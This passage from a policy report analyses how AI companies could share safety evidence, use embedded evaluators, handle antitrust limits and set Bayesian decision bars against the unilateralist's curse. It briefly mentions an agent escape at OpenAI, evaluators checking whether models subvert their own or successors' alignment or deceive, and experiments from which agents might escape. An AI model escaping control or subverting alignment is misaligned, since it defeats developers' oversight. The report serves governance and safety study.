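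Testing a finished model comes too late to inform a scaling decision. The AI safety organization Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Many risks also depend as much on the company's procedures and monitoring as on the model. The July escape of OpenAI's agents came from an earlier stage of development, so testing the final version could not have caught it.

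### What companies have shared

Existing arrangements cover parts of this. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. This is the right kind of information to pool, but the agreement does not require a company to consult the others before it launches a model.

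A few months later Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results in August 2025. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated too readily with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, because they avoided answering when unsure. Each company learned from methods it had not designed, which is how pooling reduces shared errors. But the tested models were already on the market, so the exchange could improve later models but could not affect the decision to release these.

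The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on November 9, 2026, adds a promise to share alerts about serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The call also promises outside testing "where appropriate", but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The alerts could be valuable because they would share facts that only one company holds. But they arrive after something has gone wrong, when the company may already have been running the risky system for months.

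Embedded evaluators are outside safety assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a company. They come closer to deliberation because they can see the company's evidence while it is still deciding. Amodei made them the first step of his plan for slowing AI development. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, "like compute or training information", is commercially sensitive. The evaluators are therefore meant to study the evidence privately and report their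 conclusions with reasons.

OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months and investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment. The team will look at training, testing and internal use, and may explain publicly what limits it worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower pilot, a six-week on-site review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behavior such as deception.

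OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of Altman's pledge, though he praises the choice of assessors and concedes that it may satisfy the White House accord, under which companies agreed to work with outside evaluators. The difference in access matters for deliberation because an evaluator with a fixed list of questions can check the company's answers but is less likely to discover something nobody thought to ask about.

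### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The fullest trial of sharing information relevant to a scaling decision took place at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026, when METR studied how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Any developer deciding how fast to train its next model would want the answer, including Anthropic's rivals. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

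The access was extensive. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what the access covered, which includes figures for the main stages of training, the computing power devoted to each, the scores of unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. One published basis for this estimate is an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

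Readers cannot check the rest of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

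Anthropic's reason for the redactions is a serious one under the principle of conformity. If the redacted pages would help other companies speed up, publishing them would be a risky step like the one Rotblat took. But the redactions also protect a commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the missing material is dangerous rather than just commercially valuable. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Without that right, the public would not know that the published case was incomplete.

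The result is a partial form of deliberation, in effect limited to Anthropic and METR. METR saw data and reasoning and could form its own judgment. OpenAI and Google received METR's conclusion, the published part of the evidence and a description of what was missing. They can give weight to METR's opinion, but like everyone else they cannot examine most of what led to it or notice a mistake in it, so they can only defer.

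METR also assesses OpenAI, so it could in principle carry knowledge between companies. It might notice that two developers share a flawed assumption, or that a danger one has dismissed has already appeared at the other. But Anthropic redacts this sort of information to keep it from other developers, so METR could probably pass on little beyond its overall judgment. A better intermediary would have every company's permission to use all the evidence in one joint assessment, even if it published only the result.

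A related review shows why access to the underlying evidence matters. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. A rival that had only the public report would have been more confident than Anthropic was that the speed-up was below two.

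People who had read the same private report still did not fully agree. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators accept that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but think the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain how to put it together. The two parties had most of the same facts, and their remaining disagreement is the kind that Bostrom and colleagues predict.

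Their reviews may nonetheless be narrowing the gap. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) already drew on unredacted drafts. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey with loosely framed questions. On November 10, five days after the latest assessment, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the outside review had some influence.

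Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science of losing control of AI is too young for evaluators to verify claims about it the way an auditor verifies accounts. Companies don't make standardized claims about safety, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to escape control. Safety standards can develop only if many people can see and criticize the evidence. If this is right, a small group with private access may agree and still be wrong. Adding evaluators would help less than the arithmetic implies, because they would all rely on the same immature methods.

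### Antitrust law

Even companies that want to deliberate have to consider whether American law allows it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, but it does not apply to a company that decides by itself to delay a model. Anthropic's postponement of its next training run therefore does not raise this problem.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever the justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a coordinated pause has the form of an agreement to limit output, since competitors promise each other not to develop or sell certain products for a time.

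Sharing information is legally safer than agreeing to pause, but not always safe. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969) that competitors had broken the law by telling each other their prices on request. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), it explained that exchanges of information are not automatically illegal and that their effects matter. Companies therefore probably run little risk by sharing methods for testing models, incident reports or evidence of a dangerous capability. Sharing launch dates, planned training runs and computing budgets is riskier, because it lets each company predict how much its competitors will produce. Unfortunately, companies deliberating about scaling need these facts most.

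A promise to wait is riskier still. If five companies agree not to launch until all have commented, they have agreed to delay their products, even if only by two weeks. A company lowers the risk by sharing its evidence and then deciding for itself, but it also loses the assurance that the others will wait.

Felstead uses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett to show how the legal risk of a pause depends on its design. Under their scheme, developers test models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until someone has investigated the danger and found a remedy. If each company decides freely whether to stop, the legal risk is small. If all of them sign a contract to stop, a court might treat the contract as a bare restriction of output. In an intermediate version, each company signs a separate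 contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. Features such as commitments, notification, verification and penalties make a pause reliable, but they also prove that an agreement exists.

Safety may not be an accepted defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harms are catastrophic and fall on people who are not party to any transaction. But a company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, class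 actions, and state attorneys general who need not follow federal policy. These risks can discourage even cooperation that would turn out to be lawful.

Three routes might reduce the uncertainty. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidelines that explain when a court should weigh a safety pause on its merits. They have opened a joint inquiry into collaboration among competitors, and several respondents have asked for protection of safety work. Companies could also submit a specific plan to the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan, or to the Commission for an advisory opinion. Neither the letter nor the opinion would bind private plaintiffs or the states. A statute requiring developers to stop at defined thresholds would be the most secure route, because obeying the law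 is not a conspiracy. Felstead regards this as the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.

Many antitrust specialists oppose a general exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that most of the experts it consulted rejected one but would welcome guidance. The Chamber chose the experts and doesn't say how many gave each answer, so this is not a survey. One expert wanted the government to regulate in advance instead, arguing that the leading developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives. Another recalled "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse".

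Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, but companies could already do plenty of others. Nothing in Felstead's analysis suggests that a company takes a serious legal risk by giving an evaluator the results of safety tests its model failed, or by letting a competitor test its model before launch. Antitrust law is therefore a good explanation for why companies have not paused together, but not for why they withhold safety evidence.

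### The danger of a cartel

Bostrom and colleagues raised a moral counterpart to the legal objection in 2013. A principle that helps a group's members act together also makes the group more powerful, which may be bad for everyone else. Their example is a cartel of mafia bosses, each of whom could destroy it by leaving. Society is better off if every boss leaves as soon as leaving seems best to him. If the bosses consulted each other and conformed, the cartel would last longer. Limiting the principle to people who serve the common good does not answer the objection, because the bosses may sincerely believe that they do.

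Collective deliberation among AI companies would be similar in structure to a meeting of mafia bosses. A few rich firms would meet privately and decide how fast a technology that affects everyone should develop, and any new competitor would face their combined judgment. Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, a question that is more pressing when the leading company also proposes the rules.

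In the pooling model, the danger can arise even when every company acts in good faith. Averaging cancels errors that differ between companies but preserves any bias they share. Suppose each of five companies would gain privately from a step, and this raises its estimate by half a typical error. If the true value is −0.3, the pooled estimate is positive 67% of the time, compared with 25% if no company had a stake. As more companies of the same kind join, the figure approaches 100%, and the companies become steadily more confident in a conclusion that suits them.

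Bostrom and colleagues respond to Ellsberg's case by also counting the views of people outside the group able to act, and this works here too. In the same example, adding five equally well-informed outsiders with no stake in the outcome reduces how often the pooled estimate is positive from 67% to 44%. That is still too often for a harmful step, but the outsiders halve the bias and remove some of the random error.

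The reply depends on the outsiders being well informed, which raises the problem the HIV scientists faced, since they could not brief the public without publishing. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that insiders could imagine what the public would choose if it knew the facts, but companies with billions of dollars at stake are poor judges of what the public would choose. Embedded evaluators are a more credible substitute, because they have no stake in the outcome and can see much of the evidence. Their independence is limited, however, because the companies choose them and set the terms of access. According to Bot Mutiny, METR itself notes that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies.

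## Deferring to what peers believe

Companies may still disagree after sharing their evidence, or they may be unable to share it and have to judge alone. Epistemic deference suits both cases. Each actor still makes its own decision, but it first corrects its estimate of a step's value, because other competent people have judged the same step and may have judged it better. An actor that knows its peers' estimates moves its own toward theirs. An actor that doesn't know them assumes its own estimate is the highest and works out what the step would be worth in that case, as a careful bidder does at an auction.

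### Learning peers' estimates

The calculation needs a prior, which is what an actor believes about steps of this kind before studying a particular one. Suppose the true values of such steps are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so that harmful and beneficial steps are equally common, and each actor's error also has variance 1. A company that estimates a release's value at +1 should then expect a true value of only 0.5, because high estimates come partly from good steps and partly from upward errors. With these variances, the two contribute equally.

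Now the company hears from four peers, who each estimate the release's value at −0.5. With these variances, the expected value is the sum of all the estimates divided by one more than their number. The five estimates, including the company's own, sum to −1, so the expected value is −1/6, or about −0.17, and the company should hold back. One report of −0.5 would have lowered the expected value to about 0.17, two to zero, and three to below zero.

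If the four peers also hear the company's +1, they too calculate −0.17. No company remains more optimistic than the rest, so the curse disappears. In the model, sharing estimates works as well as sharing all the data because each estimate sums up everything the company knows, but real estimates leave out a great deal. A company that hears four reports of −0.5 can't learn from them that its own test was broken, or that all four peers overlooked the same safeguard. But an estimate reveals far less than a test method or a training technique does, so companies could exchange estimates when exchanging the evidence would be dangerous or would help a rival catch up.

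### Allowing for being the most optimistic

Bostrom and colleagues also describe a correction that needs no communication. A rational bidder avoids the winner's curse by what economists call bid shading. It bids what the object would be worth given that its bid wins. That is less than it first expected, because winning means that everyone else thought the object worth less. An actor in a unilateralist situation can reason in the same way. If somebody else takes the step, its own choice changes nothing. Its choice matters only if everyone else holds back, so it should suppose that they do and ask what the step is worth in that case. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

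P(V* | win) = P(win | V*) × P(V*) / P(win),

where "win" means being the actor whose choice decides the matter.

Suppose again that a company's estimate is +1, and that four others act only on their own estimates. If all four hold back, all four estimates must be below zero. This lowers the expected value of the step from 0.5 to about −0.54, so the company should hold back too, even though nobody has told it anything.

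However, the other four may be making the same correction. Some of them would then hold back even though they see a modest benefit, and their restraint would be weaker evidence of harm. The actors therefore need a bar, T, that is right when all of them use it, with each going ahead only if its estimate is above T. For a step worth V, the chance that all N estimates fall below T is F(T − V)^N. The best bar is the one that maximizes

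∫ V p(V) [1 − F(T − V)^N] dV,

where p(V) is the prior. This is the value of a step multiplied by the chance that somebody takes it, averaged over all the steps the actors might face. At the best bar, an actor whose estimate is exactly T has no reason to prefer either choice, because the expected value is zero once it supposes that all the others fell short of T.

Bostrom and colleagues give the best bar as 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. The other bars in the table come from the same formula. The third column converts each bar into the confidence a company would need, based only on its own evidence, that the step is beneficial.

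| Actors | Best bar | Confidence needed | Step worth −1 goes ahead | Step worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 16% | 84% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 65% | 12% | 90% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 76% | 9% | 94% |
| 5 | 1.13 | 79% | 8% | 95% |
| 10 | 1.51 | 86% | 6% | 97% |
| 20 | 1.84 | 90% | 4% | 99% |

For five companies, the bar cuts the chance that a step worth −1 goes ahead from 58% to 8%. The group also misses 5% of the steps worth +1, whereas without the bar it would miss almost none. If the companies exchange their estimates instead, they take the harmful step only 1.3% of the time. But the bar achieves most of the improvement without anyone disclosing anything.

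The risk in the fourth column falls as the number of actors grows because very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution, so hardly any harmful steps produce an estimate as high as 1.84. If a badly conceived safety test can make a dangerous model look excellent, large errors are more common than a normal distribution implies, and a higher bar filters out fewer bad steps.

The bar also depends on how accurately the actors judge. If the typical error doubled, the best bar for five actors would rise from 1.13 to about 2.2. When a step needs everyone's agreement, an actor should instead suppose that it is the most pessimistic. If five companies can each veto a common safety standard, each should do so only if it estimates the standard's value to be below −1.13.

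### The premises

The case for deferring in this way rests on four assumptions:

- The peers are about as competent and as well informed as the actor.
- Their errors are independent of the actor's error and of each other.
- All of them start from the same prior.
- They report honestly or, if nobody communicates, they all use the same bar.

If all four conditions hold, a peer's estimate is as good a guide to the true value as the actor's own, so the actor has no reason to give its own more weight.

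Companies often differ in competence and information, but the calculation can allow for that. Suppose the company with the estimate of +1 has tested the model for months, and its typical error is half that of its peers. Its estimate then deserves four times the weight of any other, and the expected value after hearing four reports of −0.5 is +0.22 instead of −0.17. A company may also know an important fact that its peers don't. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2006) gives the example of a weather forecaster who does not know that you have been secretly seeding the clouds. You should not adopt the forecaster's 5% chance of rain, but you should ask what the forecaster would think after learning about the seeding. Similarly, a company that knows its safeguards have failed an internal test should not be reassured by a rival's favorable opinion of them.

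Both versions depend on how independent the companies' errors are. If the errors of any two companies have a correlation of 0.5, the four discouraging reports lower the expected value slightly less than before, to −0.125. Without communication, the others' restraint is also weaker evidence of harm, so the best bar for five companies falls from 1.13 to about 0.81. With this lower bar, a step worth −1 goes ahead about 12% of the time, compared with 8% when errors are independent.

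Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, warns that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". He borrows an example from G. A. Cohen, who noticed that almost all the philosophers of his generation trained at Oxford accepted a distinction between kinds of truth that most of those trained at Harvard rejected. A student who believes something because a teacher does adds no evidence beyond the teacher's belief. If three of the four pessimistic companies took their view from the same published test, those three should count as roughly one. The expected value is then zero, and the company has no clear reason to hold back or to go ahead. Agreement among labs is also weaker evidence when they copy each other's methods, and a rival that stays silent may not have judged the step.

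The best-known result in this area assumes a common prior. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if rational actors have the same prior and their probabilities for some claim are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge is a demanding condition because each actor must know the others' probabilities, know that the others know its own, know that they know that it knows theirs, and so on without end. The actors must also have common knowledge of each other's rationality.

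Aumann's theorem would lift the curse if its conditions held, because no actor would be more optimistic than the others. But the actors could still agree on a wrong answer, or even on one that their combined evidence doesn't support. Suppose I toss two coins, show one to Ann and the other to Ben, and ask each how likely it is that the coins match. Both say 50%, whatever they have seen. Their agreement is common knowledge, yet together they have enough information to settle the question. Two AI companies could be in the same position if one company's model were dangerous only in combination with a tool that the other had tested.

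The theorem also assumes that people start from the same priors, which Bostrom and colleagues consider its most problematic assumption. Given the five estimates from before, one of +1 and four of −0.5, a company whose prior has a mean of 0 arrives at −0.17. A company that began by expecting steps of this kind to be worth +1.5 arrives at +0.08 and goes ahead. Both have used all the estimates and calculated correctly. Much of the disagreement about AI seems to be of this type, because people interpret the same test results with very different expectations about advanced technology.

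Competitors may also misreport their estimates. Suppose a company estimates the value of a release at +1 and its four peers honestly report 0. The expected value is +0.17, so the company should go ahead. If one peer wants to delay the release and reports −1.5 instead, the expected value falls to −0.08, which reverses the decision. The company can't check that peer's estimate if all it receives is a number.

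A rival's decisions deserve less deference than its honest beliefs would. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) study when someone should let an AI system decide for them, and their conditions can also be applied to rival companies. If two parties share the same values, one should hand over every decision only if it has "total trust" in the other. This means that whenever it learns that the other expects some quantity to be at least t, it comes to expect at least t itself. If their values differ, handing over every decision also requires near-perfect alignment, which rival companies are far from having. When one of them releases a model, the decision reflects its need for revenue as well as its view of the danger. Deferring on a narrow question is easier to justify, and Herrmann and colleagues show that it can be rational even when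 values differ considerably. A company might sensibly accept a rival's finding that a particular safeguard fails without accepting its view on whether to release.

### How much a peer's opinion should count

Philosophers disagree about how far peers should move toward each other's views, even when the peers have seen the same evidence. Elga defends the "equal weight view". He counts someone as your peer on a question if you think you would each be equally likely to be wrong if you disagreed about it. On Elga's view, when you do disagree, you should give your own conclusion no more weight than your peer's.

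Elga's main argument is that the alternative leads to an absurd conclusion. In his example, you and a friend judge a long series of close horse races, and you consider the friend as good a judge as you are. Whenever you disagree about the winner, you are 70% confident that you are right. After a hundred disagreements, you would expect to have been right in about seventy of them and would conclude that you are the better judge, even though nobody has told you the result of any race. In the same way, a company could come to think itself the best judge in the industry if it assumed, each time a rival objected to a release, that the rival had probably made the mistake.

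Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, reaches a similar conclusion from cases. In one, two doctors have studied the same records of a seriously ill patient and discussed them thoroughly. The first gives theory A a probability of 65% and theory B 35%, and the second gives the reverse. Theory A calls for an excruciating treatment. Christensen thinks the first doctor cannot admit that the colleague's opinion has just as much support and still prescribe that treatment. The doctor should either find a fault in the colleague's reasoning or move toward the colleague's view.

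Kelly objects that this leaves out the evidence itself. Suppose two people study the same evidence, which supports 20% confidence in a claim, and one arrives at 20% while the other arrives at 80%. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 50%, even though one reasoned well and the other badly. Now suppose the evidence supports 30%, but one person arrives at 70% and the other at 90%. They compare notes and settle on 80%, and under the equal weight view they are now entitled to that confidence. This second case is more worrying for AI companies, because two overconfident companies could reassure each other in the same way.

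Kelly's own account, which he calls the total evidence view, counts both the original evidence and the peers' opinions. Someone who judged the evidence correctly should move toward a mistaken peer's opinion, but may go less than halfway. Kelly imagines a mathematician who has found a valid proof that every colleague, working independently, declares unsound. It would be unreasonable for the mathematician to remain practically certain. As more independent peers give their opinions, those opinions make up more of the total evidence and can eventually outweigh the original reasons. So even on Kelly's view, a lone optimist should usually become much less confident, provided the others judged independently.

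The equal weight view also sometimes allows a person to keep their belief when a peer disagrees. In a case that Elga takes from Christensen, two friends split the bill for a modest dinner, and one calculates a share of $28 and the other $280. The first friend may dismiss the second's answer, because before doing the sum they would have expected an answer that looked absurd to be wrong. But if each friend finds the other's answer equally absurd, and such disputes have gone either way in the past, both answers again get equal weight. The dispute about extinction from AI looks more like this second case, since people who put the risk at a few percent and people who put it above 90% tend to find each other's numbers unbelievable.

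Philosophers have not settled this dispute. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* answers Kelly by defending a position close to Elga's. Weatherson's *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* (2013) points out that the equal weight view undermines itself, because many able philosophers reject it and anyone who accepts it should therefore become less confident in it.

A company can choose a default without waiting for the answer. Kelly may well be right that good reasoning earns extra weight, but, as he acknowledges, a company that has misread the evidence usually feels as sure as one that has read it correctly. Under the principle of conformity, a company should judge a policy by how it would work on average if everyone followed it. If companies could stand firm whenever their reasoning was good, every confident company would in practice do so. Equal weight is therefore the better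 default. A company should depart from it only for an advantage that it could have named before the disagreement arose, such as months of additional testing.

### Whether rational actors are cursed at all

Without communication, each actor relies on the others to use the same bar. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse*, considers actors who cannot communicate, agree on the value of every outcome, and are equally likely to receive any given piece of evidence. He proves that if they all follow the best strategy available to them as a group of identical actors, no single actor can improve the expected result by changing its own strategy, such as by using a different bar. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium.

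The proof uses the symmetry between the actors. When one of the N actors changes its strategy slightly, the expected result changes by 1/N of what it would if they all made the same change. Because the shared strategy is already the best, a small change by everybody cannot help, so a small change by one actor cannot help either. Large changes by one actor are no better, since the expected result is linear in that actor's probabilities of going ahead. Armstrong notes that the actors could probably do better if they had different roles, but identical actors who cannot communicate have no way to assign them.

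The equilibrium is weaker when the strategy involves chance. In the earlier example of lights that are right 75% of the time, the best plan for five actors was to go ahead on green with a probability of 43%. If four of them do this, the expected result is the same whether the fifth acts on every green light or on none. But if all five act on every green light, the chance of a harmful step returns to 76%. A fixed bar for graded estimates avoids this problem because it involves no randomness.

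*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* uses the same kind of reasoning to object that acting on one's own judgment is not generally an equilibrium, so fully rational altruists would not do it. In the lights example, if you see green and believe that the other four act whenever they see green, your choice matters only if all four have seen red. With one green light and four red ones, the chance that the step is beneficial is only 1 in 28, so you should hold back. But if everyone reasons like this, nobody ever acts, and you can learn nothing from the others' restraint about what they saw. Your green light then means a 75% chance of benefit again, so you should act. This reasoning reaches a stable answer only at the 43% plan, where acting and holding back are equally good.

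At that point, adding actors no longer makes harm certain. As their number grows without limit, the chance of a harmful step approaches about 42%, and the chance of a beneficial one approaches about 81%. If they all acted on every green light instead, the chance of a harmful step would approach 100%.

This argument is sound for ideal reasoners, but Bostrom and colleagues doubt that anyone reasons this way. People have limited powers of calculation, and they can seldom reduce the value of a real step to a single number and compare it with a threshold. The actor also has to know the prior, the size of the errors, how many others there are, and that the others are following the same strategy. A note in the 2013 version adds that the model can include different priors, shared information and an uncertain number of actors, but only by becoming far more complicated.

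*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites contrary evidence from research on federal auctions, in which firms bid in an impressively rational way, apparently allowing for the winner's curse. But a firm that bids in many auctions finds out what each object was worth and loses its own money when it overpays. AI companies have little opportunity to learn the right discount from experience, because they have made only a few decisions to release a model with dangerous capabilities and may never learn how much harm a release did or would have done.

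In his 2016 reply, Armstrong thought existing safeguards were inadequate in some cases, including when there is a small chance of an extreme disaster. Because such events are rare, people have little data and rely heavily on theoretical models, so their estimates differ widely. In this report's terms, the typical error is larger, so the bar should be higher. His example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous to study them. When challenged, the researchers relied on internal reviews and on reviewers whose priorities were close to their own. These are standard tools, but nobody designed them for this kind of risk.

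Armstrong also distinguished between companies by size. A large technology company can release an innovation to so many people at once that governments may be unable to remove it later, even if it harms a large group, so it should not rely on its own "naïve initial judgement". A small company has less need to worry, because regulators can more easily deal with its products afterwards. By this reasoning, the leading AI companies have the strongest duty to apply a discount, but a small company that publishes a capable model's weights has as much reason for caution as a large one.

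### What deference asks of an AI company

Suppose a company wanted to follow this form of the principle when deciding whether to release a model. The procedure below is an illustration and does not describe any company's practice.

1. Before it knows what its rivals have decided, the company records its estimate of the release's value to the world, with a figure for how confident it is that the release would do more good than harm.
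2. It counts the companies, including itself, that could take the same step during the period in which the step would matter.
3. It goes ahead only if its confidence exceeds a level that rises with the count. With the assumptions used above, that level is 65% for two companies, 79% for five and 86% for ten.
4. If it learns a rival's actual estimate, it averages that estimate in and removes the rival from the count. Otherwise it would allow for the same rival's doubts twice.

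A company that is 75% confident would release the model if it had one capable rival and hold it back if it had four. While holding back, the company could gather more evidence, which might raise its confidence above 79% or lower it further. It could also offer access through its own service before publishing the weights. A smaller margin is enough for a step the company can reverse, because a mistake does less harm.

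The procedure takes few resources and no cooperation between companies, and it raises no obvious antitrust problem, since each company decides for itself. But the company has to know how accurate its judgments usually are. The best evidence would be a record of its past estimates and how they turned out, which is worth keeping even if the company never applies a discount. Some of the outcomes that matter most have never happened, so the company will still have to guess at part of its typical error.

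Another weak point is the count of companies that can take the step, because a mistake in it can lead to many more wrong decisions. If ten companies can take the step but each believes there are only two, they use a bar of 0.54, and a step worth −1 goes ahead 47% of the time instead of 6%. If there are only two and each believes there are ten, they miss 48% of the steps worth +1 instead of 10%.

This uncertainty is acute when the company is deciding whether to scale. It may not know which rivals have the computing power and methods for a comparable training run, and it usually cannot see how they judge the danger. It can still apply a margin to allow for what it doesn't know. If there are equally likely to be two actors or ten, the best bar is about 1.1, which corresponds to a confidence of 78% and is slightly closer to the bar for ten than to the bar for two.

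The silent correction may not fit every decision, because it requires a company to suppose that its own choice decides the outcome. That makes sense for an internal experiment from which agents might escape, since one company can cause such an accident alone. A company planning such an experiment should therefore want a margin beyond its own estimate that the safeguards will hold. The correction makes much less sense for the general pace of AI development, which no single company decides, so a company has no case to imagine in which its choice is decisive.

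Learning what rivals believe remains useful for both kinds of scaling decision. If four other developers privately thought that automated AI research was moving too fast to control, a fifth would have good reason to revise its own view, even though it could not stop the race by acting on the new one. At present, a company can seldom find out reliably what its rivals privately think. Public statements are a poor substitute because companies make them partly for investors, regulators and recruits.

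### Discounts that a company applies to itself

Commercial interest makes the procedure unreliable. Unlike a bidder, an overoptimistic AI company may gain customers from a release while most of the harm falls on other people, so the company can profit from the error that the discount is supposed to correct. *Democratising AI* (2023) argues that fierce competition and large financial incentives make developers liable to build and release models rashly, and compares them with BP, whose cost-cutting led to an environmental disaster. The comparison does not measure how biased AI companies are, but even a moderate bias makes the procedure much less reliable.

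Suppose five companies all use the correct bar of 1.13, but the prospect of profit raises each one's estimate by half a typical error. The chance that a step worth −1 goes ahead rises from 8% to 23%. If the bias is 1.13, it cancels the margin and the risk returns to 58%, the same as if no company had corrected for the curse. Every company would still have followed the procedure, and its records would show a careful discount.

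A company controls other inputs besides the estimate. It can decide that its lead is long enough to leave just one real competitor, which lowers the confidence it needs from 79% to 65%. It can judge that its typical error is small. It can also conclude that its cautious rivals are not peers, because they lack its expertise or want to slow it down. A company can make each of these judgments honestly, and each may be true. But the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, whom Bostrom and colleagues cite, describe persistent disagreement as a kind of self-deception, in which people overrate how well they allow for their own fallibility. A company whose staff hold valuable shares in it has more reason than most to do this.

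A company can avoid some of the bias by fixing the count and the margin before it sees the test results, and by publishing both so that outsiders notice if it changes them later. It can judge whether a rival is a peer by the rival's past record instead of its opinion of the present release. It can also ask embedded evaluators to make the estimate, since they gain nothing from a launch. But as long as the company may overrule the result, it can apply the discount when little is at stake and find reasons to waive it when commercial pressure is greatest. If it gives up that power and obeys the margin even when it is convinced the margin is too high, it is following a norm of restraint rather than correcting its belief.

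## Restraint as a moral norm: the candidate rules

A norm of restraint governs what an actor does, not what it believes. Bostrom and colleagues summarize this as "comply in action, defy in thought". They propose the norm for cases where the actors cannot end their disagreement by talking or by adjusting their beliefs. A company that values a release at +1 when four peers disagree can keep that estimate and state it publicly, without lowering it to −0.17, as long as it does not release the model.

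### Two senses of moral deference

Bostrom and colleagues call this form moral deference, but philosophers usually use that term differently. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, describes the usual sense as forming moral beliefs based on what other people assert, as when someone thinks a war is just only because a friend said so. Covaci (2019), in *Against Moral Deference*, also includes acting solely on an expert's judgment. In both definitions the person relies on somebody else being right, whereas an actor who follows a norm of restraint may think everybody else is wrong.

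Many objections to borrowing moral beliefs therefore do not apply to an actor who has worked through the question and kept its own answer. Critics say that people who borrow a moral belief do not understand the reasons for it, lack the feelings that should go with it, or never acquire practical wisdom.

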